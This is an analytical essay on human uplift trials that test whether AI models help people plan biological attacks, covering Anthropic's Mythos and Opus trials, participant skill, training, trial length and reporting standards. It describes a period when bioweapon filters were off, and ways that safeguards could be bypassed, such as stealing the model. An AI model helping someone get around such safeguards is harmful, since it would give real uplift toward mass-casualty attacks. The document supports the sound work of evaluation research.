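Anthropic included skilled AI users in its trials of Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. In one exercise, each of five teams planning a biological attack included a biologist, someone with operational experience and a language model "power-user". In another, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Inexperience with AI is therefore unlikely to explain weak results in these exercises, though lack of time still could.

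In the rice exercise, three pairs included a specialist in plant disease and three included a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist pairs beat every specialist pair. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that the model might be near the higher threshold. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No pair worked without the model, so the time saved is an expert guess.

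Each of the five attack plans had at least one critical gap. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher threshold, but with much less confidence than for earlier models. Its main reasons were that the model rarely produced original ideas and was poor at judging which plans would work.

Anthropic also treated the need for skill as a reason to think the threshold had not been crossed. In its experience, getting the best scientific work from a model takes scientific expertise, skill with AI and often repeated attempts, and results quickly get worse without them. It also gave less weight to impressive results from short-term use, because AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests.

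Both observations may be correct, but the first is a weak reason for reassurance about the higher threshold, which concerns a well-resourced team that could hire someone who is good with AI or spend months learning. The first observation applies better to a lone beginner, but Anthropic already treats the model as having crossed the lower threshold for that kind of attacker.

A better test is whether skilled users can get around the model's weaknesses. Anthropic expected better prompts and software to fix some of them, such as invented citations and a tendency to forget instructions during long sessions. In the September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded that gaps in the model's ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". If those gaps persist over months as well as days, practice would not take a team across the threshold.

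Anthropic repeated the rice exercise for Mythos 5.1, this time with five pairs. The specialists did slightly better than the generalists, reversing the earlier result, although graders could not reliably tell their work apart. Such a reversal is unsurprising with so few teams. The card reports no comparison with people who had only the internet. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

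Mythos 5.1's developer acknowledged two of the limits: timed tests may miss the risk from general improvements that make biological research more productive, and even researchers with a lot of AI experience find it hard to get the most out of a model. It did not estimate the size of either effect. It gave Mythos 5.1 the same extra protections as Mythos 5, restricting access to advanced biology, while maintaining that neither model had crossed the higher threshold.

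An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed the threshold. But the reviewers object that the verdict depends heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that no outside group checked the biological evidence.

The reviewers also point out that tight limits can lower the performance of a model working alone. In one test of designing genetic sequences, Anthropic gave people two to three hours, while the model got up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, worth about $50. Valuing people's time at specialists' rates of pay, the reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources. They want Anthropic to raise the model's allowance or show how its score changes with a larger one.

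### Verdicts without a human trial

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no human trials for models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. The published evidence on these models came mainly from tests without human participants. Amazon, an exception among large developers, ran a trial with 527 people, far more than in any of Anthropic's trials.

Such tests avoid the problem of inexperienced users, but their results can conflict. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory protocols, below the expert average of 54%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, leading models from OpenAI and Google outscored expert virologists by a wide margin. A developer therefore has to decide which test to give more weight.

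Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. A near-perfect score can't rule out a dangerous ability, so the developer needs stronger evidence, such as a human trial, or has to add safeguards without knowing how much uplift the model gives.

### When a small allowance would change the result

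Opus 4.5 missed its first cut-off by so little that allowing for participants' inexperience would have changed the trial's result. The ten people who used the model averaged 0.668, 1.97 times the control group's average of about 0.34.

If one of the ten got no benefit from the model and scored the same as an average control, the other nine would have averaged about 0.70, or 2.08 times the controls' score. A single person who used the model badly could therefore have kept the ratio below 2. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether there was such a person, but one in a group of ten would hardly be surprising.

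On one reading, Anthropic should have treated 1.97 as crossing the threshold. The company had warned of several limitations of the trial but had not allowed for any that could understate uplift. It had also been more cautious with Opus 4, whose ratio was about 10% below the threshold, than with Opus 4.5, whose ratio was less than 2% below. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments can create a false sense of security when they assume that a lack of laboratory know-how will stop attackers. Anthropic relied partly on that assumption when it discounted written protocols because they may not predict success in a laboratory.

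On the second reading, the exact ratio mattered little because Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 protections. If an attacker can't get dangerous answers out of the model, underestimating how much those answers would help does less harm. This is a good defence of the Opus 4 decision, where the trial and the safeguards concerned the same kind of attacker.

It works less well for Opus 4.5. ASL-3 protections are Anthropic's response to the lower threshold, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but the 1.97 result concerned the higher threshold, which covers state programmes. Counting that result as a crossing would have left Anthropic with one fewer test to rule out the higher threshold, a conclusion it already found less clear than it wanted. The crossing alone would not have settled the matter, because the model still averaged too many critical failures to meet the second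 cut-off and fell short on some computer-based biology tasks.

With Mythos 5, the company extended its precautions to the higher threshold. It released a public version, Claude Fable 5, with filters that send requests for advanced biology research to a weaker model. Vetted scientists can apply for fuller access. Underestimating the uplift that users of the public version could get now matters less, but legitimate researchers who have not been vetted lose some of the model's help.

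These precautions can fail in practice. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters had been off for eleven months without the company noticing, though the chats came from contractors rather than the public. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the disclosure, the lapse led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low".

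Filters also do nothing once someone has a copy of the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that releasing a model for anyone to download is often irreversible, so a developer that does this can't add protection later if a trial understated the uplift. Anthropic wrote that even with Mythos 5, which stays on the company's servers, a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access without safeguards, for example by stealing the model. Such a state could also give its scientists months to practise, so a 16-hour trial is most likely to underestimate uplift for the attackers that safeguards are least able to stop.

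## Choosing participants, training and duration

Before recruiting participants for a misuse uplift trial, researchers have to decide which attackers the participants will represent. That choice determines how skilled with AI the participants should be and how much time they should have to complete the task.

### Whom participants should represent

Ordinary novices are the natural participants if the danger comes mainly from how many novices might attempt an attack. Suppose a country has 250 million adults, of whom 250,000 have a doctorate in a relevant science, and one adult in a million would try to cause mass deaths. There would be about 250 would-be attackers without such a doctorate and, on average, only 0.25 with one. A specialist would have to be about a thousand times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. Many of the 250 would also use AI carelessly, like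 the attacker who broke into 14 companies with vague prompts, so a sample of AI enthusiasts would not represent them.

The argument for recruiting practised users is that someone prepared to spend a year on an attack can spend the first few weeks learning to use a model properly. People who never bother to learn are also unlikely to finish a project with many stages, so they add little to the danger even if there are many of them. If a few very persistent people account for nearly all the risk, the average result for everyone else is a poor measure of that risk.

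Experts need the least help to become dangerous, because they have fewer gaps in their knowledge and can recognise a good answer. A better model may therefore help them before it helps novices, so a trial of experts would give an earlier warning. Some past attackers were scientists. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had scientifically trained members, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases cast doubt on the assumption that specialists are no more likely than other people to attempt an attack.

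Even if novices are the main danger, a trial of novices may not detect the added risk. In the example above, a model that raised specialists' chance of success from 20% to 40% would add 0.05 expected attacks. A rise of 0.02 percentage points among the 250 novices would add the same number, but no affordable trial could detect a rise that small. Trials of practised users and experts are useful partly because any effect on them is more likely to be large enough to measure.

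When developers define a threshold by technical background, the best single group of participants is probably people who are new to the subject but experienced with AI. They have as little training in the subject as most potential attackers, and they use models about as well as a motivated attacker would learn to. Measuring uplift for experts requires a separate trial.

Gupta and colleagues defined their population with unusual precision. Participants in the biological scenario needed at least one university-level course in a field such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have completed a degree in the life sciences. The nuclear scenario had no such minimum. The biological criteria excluded most complete beginners as well as experts, but did not require any skill with AI.

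Experts are harder to study because they vary widely. A recent graduate and a professor with twenty years in virology may both count as experts. Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, with half the experts using the model first. In the post for METR, Righetti argues that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, because it is harder to recruit experts, define success in original research and supervise the work safely.

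### What practitioners recommend

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people who had run uplift studies and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. The only interviewee who worked at an AI company predicted that newcomers to AI would show little uplift without about six months of learning.

That is one practitioner's judgement, and the paper reports no experiment to support it. Six months seems to be an example rather than an estimate of how long learning takes. The workplace studies found little improvement from months of ordinary use, so the prediction is more plausible for someone who deliberately practises.

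One interviewee wanted to separate today's users from future ones, but this is hard to do by repeating a trial with a new model. Another pointed out that the same participants would be more familiar with AI six months later, so a change in their results would not come from the new model alone.

The interviewees suggested four ways to deal with differences in participants' AI skill: selecting participants for skill, balancing skill across the two arms, teaching it before the trial, or adjusting for it in the analysis. Only selection and teaching can correct an underestimate caused by inexperience, since balancing and adjusting don't raise the group's skill level.

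### When researchers randomised training

The best evidence on training comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. About half the consultants worked on new product development, which suited the model. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities.

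| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality score | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Product tasks: average time | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Business problem: correct answers | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Business problem: score for coherence | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

On the product tasks, GPT-4 raised quality by 1.30 points, and training added another 0.18. People could therefore get most of the benefit without the training.

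On the business problem, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than those without it, and the trained users did worst. The 11-point gap between trained and untrained users could be due to chance (95% interval from about 23 points worse to 1 point better). Even so, the result gives no sign that training protected people from the model's mistakes. The trained group's answers were the most coherent, so the wrong ones may have been harder to spot.

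Dell'Acqua, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that people using AI on this problem would "kind of switch off their brains" and follow its recommendation. A course on prompts could make this worse if it gave people more confidence in the model without teaching them to check its answers.

In a misuse trial, a course that encouraged participants to rely on models could lower the measured uplift if the models often recommended the wrong materials, as they did in the Cambridge laboratory. A better course would include problems that the models get wrong, so that participants practise catching their errors.

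Training can also improve how people use a model without improving their results. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a trial in an introductory programming course, found that brief instruction led students to write better prompts for learning. Students took a follow-up test about six weeks later, on paper and without AI, so it could measure what they remembered but not whether they could still get more help from a model.

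The training in both experiments was brief. The results give reason to doubt that a short course can turn beginners into skilled users, but they don't show what months of practice with feedback would do.

### Bringing more skill into a trial

Researchers can screen applicants by giving them a model and an unrelated problem, then admitting those who use the model well. In the earlier dilution example, three in ten participants used the model well, and the trial needed about 163 people per arm. If screening raised that share to nine in ten and controls still succeeded 5% of the time, the measured gain would rise from 9 percentage points to 27, and the trial would need only about 29 people per arm. Researchers might have to test 200 applicants to find 58 people for the two arms, but a short test costs much less than a place in a long trial.

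Recruitment is still a serious problem. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people, but only over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable results, even though the study did not require AI skill. Experienced AI users may also refuse to join a trial that could assign them to the control arm, as METR found with programmers. A trial that screens its participants measures uplift only for people who would pass the screening.

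Stratifying means sorting participants by AI experience and randomising within each level. It lets researchers compare the model's effect on beginners with its effect on practised users. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends it, but warns that testing whether an effect differs between groups takes about four times as many people as testing the overall effect. Each group has half the participants, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The fourfold figure assumes that the difference between the groups is as large as the overall effect. If the difference is half as large, the figure rises to about sixteen times.

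A difference between practised and inexperienced users would not prove that experience caused it, because practised users may also be more able or more persistent. Randomly assigning training avoids this problem. McCaslin and colleagues advise training both arms, because training only the model arm might also teach its members some biology. Most of the practitioners they interviewed thought participants should have AI training or experience when a trial is meant to test the most a model could do.

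Researchers who want to measure the effect of training need a comparison group that gets a different lesson. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) compares a 45-minute lesson in prompting with an ordinary programming session of the same length. Because both groups get a lesson, a difference between them is less likely to come from the extra attention that any lesson provides.

A trial could also include a separate group of practised users, half with the model and half without. Recruiting people who already have the skill is cheaper than training beginners, but training them would test the effect of practice directly. Paying 50 beginners $25 an hour to practise for 10 hours a week over six months would cost $325,000 before the trial began, about a sixth of the Cambridge trial's budget. The practice tasks should be unrelated to the trial's subject so that participants remain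 novices in it.

Running the model alone is the cheapest way to check whether participants could have got more from it. If the model does much better alone than participants do with it, that is a reason to test more skilled people. A small gap is less informative, because a skilled user might catch mistakes that the model would miss.

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested having AI agents attempt the task in a pilot study to find flaws, such as a way to get a high score without doing the work. Agents would be a poor guide to how long participants need, since they work much faster than people and make different mistakes.

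### Allowing more time

Researchers can use a long trial to estimate what a shorter one would have found if they record each person's progress along the way. These records also show whether the gap between the arms was still growing when the trial ended. The estimate is only approximate, because people who know they have eight weeks may work more slowly on the first day.

Scoring intermediate steps helps when few people finish, but it takes a lot of expert time. In the Amazon trial, at least two technical and two operational specialists graded each plan, and the organisers brought in another grader when scores differed too much. Scoring many steps also makes a false positive more likely. Gupta and colleagues corrected for this and required a gain to appear both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they revised an old one.

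The rule guards well against false alarms but could dismiss real uplift. The model's help with revising the operational parts of chemical plans came close to the threshold, but the result did not count. In at least one domain, the model had statistically significant effects in opposite directions on new plans and revised plans. A trial in which people only write a first draft could therefore give a misleading estimate of uplift for attackers who have time to revise.

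Longer trials lose more participants, which can bias the comparison if people leave the two arms at different rates. Suppose each arm has 100 people. In the model arm, 30 succeed and 10 drop out, and in the control arm, 20 succeed and 20 drop out. Counting dropouts as failures gives a gap of 10 percentage points. If half the dropouts in each arm would have succeeded had they stayed, the gap would be 5 points. Better pay for completing the trial can reduce dropout, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends tracking it by arm while the trial is running.

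Control participants also have more opportunities to break the rules and use AI in a long trial, and the measured gap between the groups shrinks when they do. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, in which control patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If 3% of the controls who haven't yet used AI start using it each week, about 22% will have done so after eight weeks and 55% after six months.

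Possible remedies for cheating include restricted laptops, keeping the two arms apart, and an "amnesty" after the study in which people can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. An amnesty is especially useful because it lets researchers estimate how much AI use their safeguards missed. But excluding everyone who admits to cheating could introduce a new bias if those people were the ones having the most trouble with the task. Bonuses make cheating more tempting, but without them participants may be much less motivated than an attacker.

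The model may also change during a trial. One interviewee described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, although its name stayed the same. If everyone gets an update at the same time, the comparison between the arms remains fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product. If only some participants get it, participants no longer all receive the same treatment.

Developers could prevent this by giving researchers a version that stays fixed for the whole study. A fixed version is best for measuring how people learn, because improvement over time can't come from a better model. It is less realistic for estimating future risk, since an attacker would switch to newer models. Four leading models came out during the Cambridge trial, so even a well-run study of a fixed version may be about an outdated model by the time it is published.

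### Rolling trials

Righetti proposes running large trials on a regular schedule, separately from model releases. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and launching it, which is too short for a trial like the one in Cambridge. They would keep using quick tests for each release, and a large trial about every six months would show whether those tests were still a good guide. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could recruit new participants continuously as models came out.

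Righetti says most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap once participants are in place. The Cambridge trial's budget was similar to those of two well-known biology benchmarks, which cost roughly $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can organise such trials is a greater obstacle than money.

A rolling trial could also separate the effect of practice from the effect of better models. Researchers could invite some earlier participants back and give them and a group of first-time participants the same new model. If the returning group did better on an unfamiliar task, practice would be a likely reason, though the people who came back might also be more motivated. Each round would need a new control group, because search engines and people's general familiarity with AI also change between rounds.

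Regular trials are less useful when a developer can't reverse its decision to release a model. Righetti's plan depends on the company being able to tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds more uplift than expected. A company can't do this with downloadable models, so they need a stronger test before release.

### A trial that varies both training and time

To learn how inexperience with models and short sessions each affect uplift, researchers could vary both in one trial. They would recruit people new to the subject and give half of them a course in using models, perhaps 40 hours with feedback. The other half would take an equally long course on an unrelated skill. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign people to the model or to the internet alone, then measure success after 8 hours and after 200 hours.

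The table gives some possible results. Each number is the gap in success rates between people with and without the model, in percentage points.

| Untrained, 8 hours | Untrained, 200 hours | Trained, 8 hours | Trained, 200 hours | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | Inexperience lowers uplift, and people don't overcome it by working on the task |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | People learn during the task, so training can replace a longer session |
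| 2 | 12 | 2 | 12 | The task takes time, and the course made no difference |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | People need both skill and time |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 | Controls catch up, so a short trial overstates long-term uplift |
| 12 | 12 | 2 | 2 | The course did harm, perhaps by making people trust the model too much |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | The model helps little, or the trial could not detect its help |

A finding of no difference between the groups would be the hardest to interpret. If almost nobody succeeded in any group, the trial had a floor effect. If many people succeeded, the model may have added little. The training course might also have failed to teach participants how to use the model, so the researchers should test everyone's skill with a model before and after the course, using a problem unrelated to the trial. Testing the model without participants would show whether it could have helped them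 more.

This design needs many participants. Suppose controls succeed 5% of the time, while people with the model succeed 14% of the time without training and 32% with it. The trial would need about 105 people in each of the four groups, or 420 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in uplift. At the Cambridge trial's average cost per participant, that would cost about $5 million, though the true figure should be lower because many costs are fixed.

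Researchers who only wanted to know whether training raises success with a model could leave out the controls and recruit about 164 people. But the training might also help people without a model, for example by teaching them to check their sources. The improvement in the model arm would then overstate how much training increased uplift.

Randomly assigning people to separate time limits would avoid the problem of people pacing themselves, but would double the number of groups. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) is a partial precedent. Its researchers required some novices using ChatGPT to study for four hours a day instead of three, over three days. Only people with ChatGPT could be assigned the extra time, so the experiment can't show whether more time widens or narrows the gap between people with and without a model.

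### Reporting what a trial did

One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers often don't make clear in their reports whether participants had a day or a week, or even what kind of task they did. Without these details, readers can't judge whether a trial understated uplift.

In their 2025 standard, McCaslin and colleagues limit the formal checklist to benchmarks but give preliminary advice on human trials in an appendix. They ask researchers to report participants' earlier experience with AI, any training participants received, and the models, safeguards and tools available to them. They also warn that people can overuse a model, for instance by forgetting that they can search the internet as well.

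The main checklist also requires developers to predict how much better a model might perform 3 to 6 months after release, as people find better ways to use it, and to explain what that would mean for risk. For models that anyone can download, they should look 12 to 24 months ahead. A similar forecast would be valuable in reports on human trials, because researchers would have to say how well future users might do instead of leaving readers to assume that those users will do no better than the participants.

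*Principles and Guidelines* (2026) covers human trials in much more detail and makes 33 recommendations. One is to require a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. A trial then needs about 70% more participants to have the same chance of detecting an effect. The stricter threshold makes sense where a false claim of benefit would do the most damage. In a misuse trial, where missing a real danger may be worse, it could make false reassurance more common unless researchers also enlarge the trial.

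The guidelines partly address this by recommending that researchers report each effect size with its interval and stop sorting results into "significant" and "non-significant". For misuse trials, the upper end of the interval is often the most important number because it shows how much uplift the trial could not rule out. According to the paper, nobody has yet tested whether following the 33 recommendations produces better studies.

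Better reporting won't settle how trial results compare with what real attackers could do. Righetti thinks nobody yet knows whether these trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect. Righetti adds that they might also underestimate it because outside developers may need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. Righetti therefore wants decision-makers to treat trials as one source of evidence among several, and researchers to publish predictions beforehand so that everyone can see how surprising a result is.

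Righetti also urges companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous requests probably took engineers months to build, and using them early gives a company time to find their weaknesses and make them block fewer harmless questions. A company that waited for a clear result from an eight-week trial would have to delay its next model or release it with safeguards it had barely tested.
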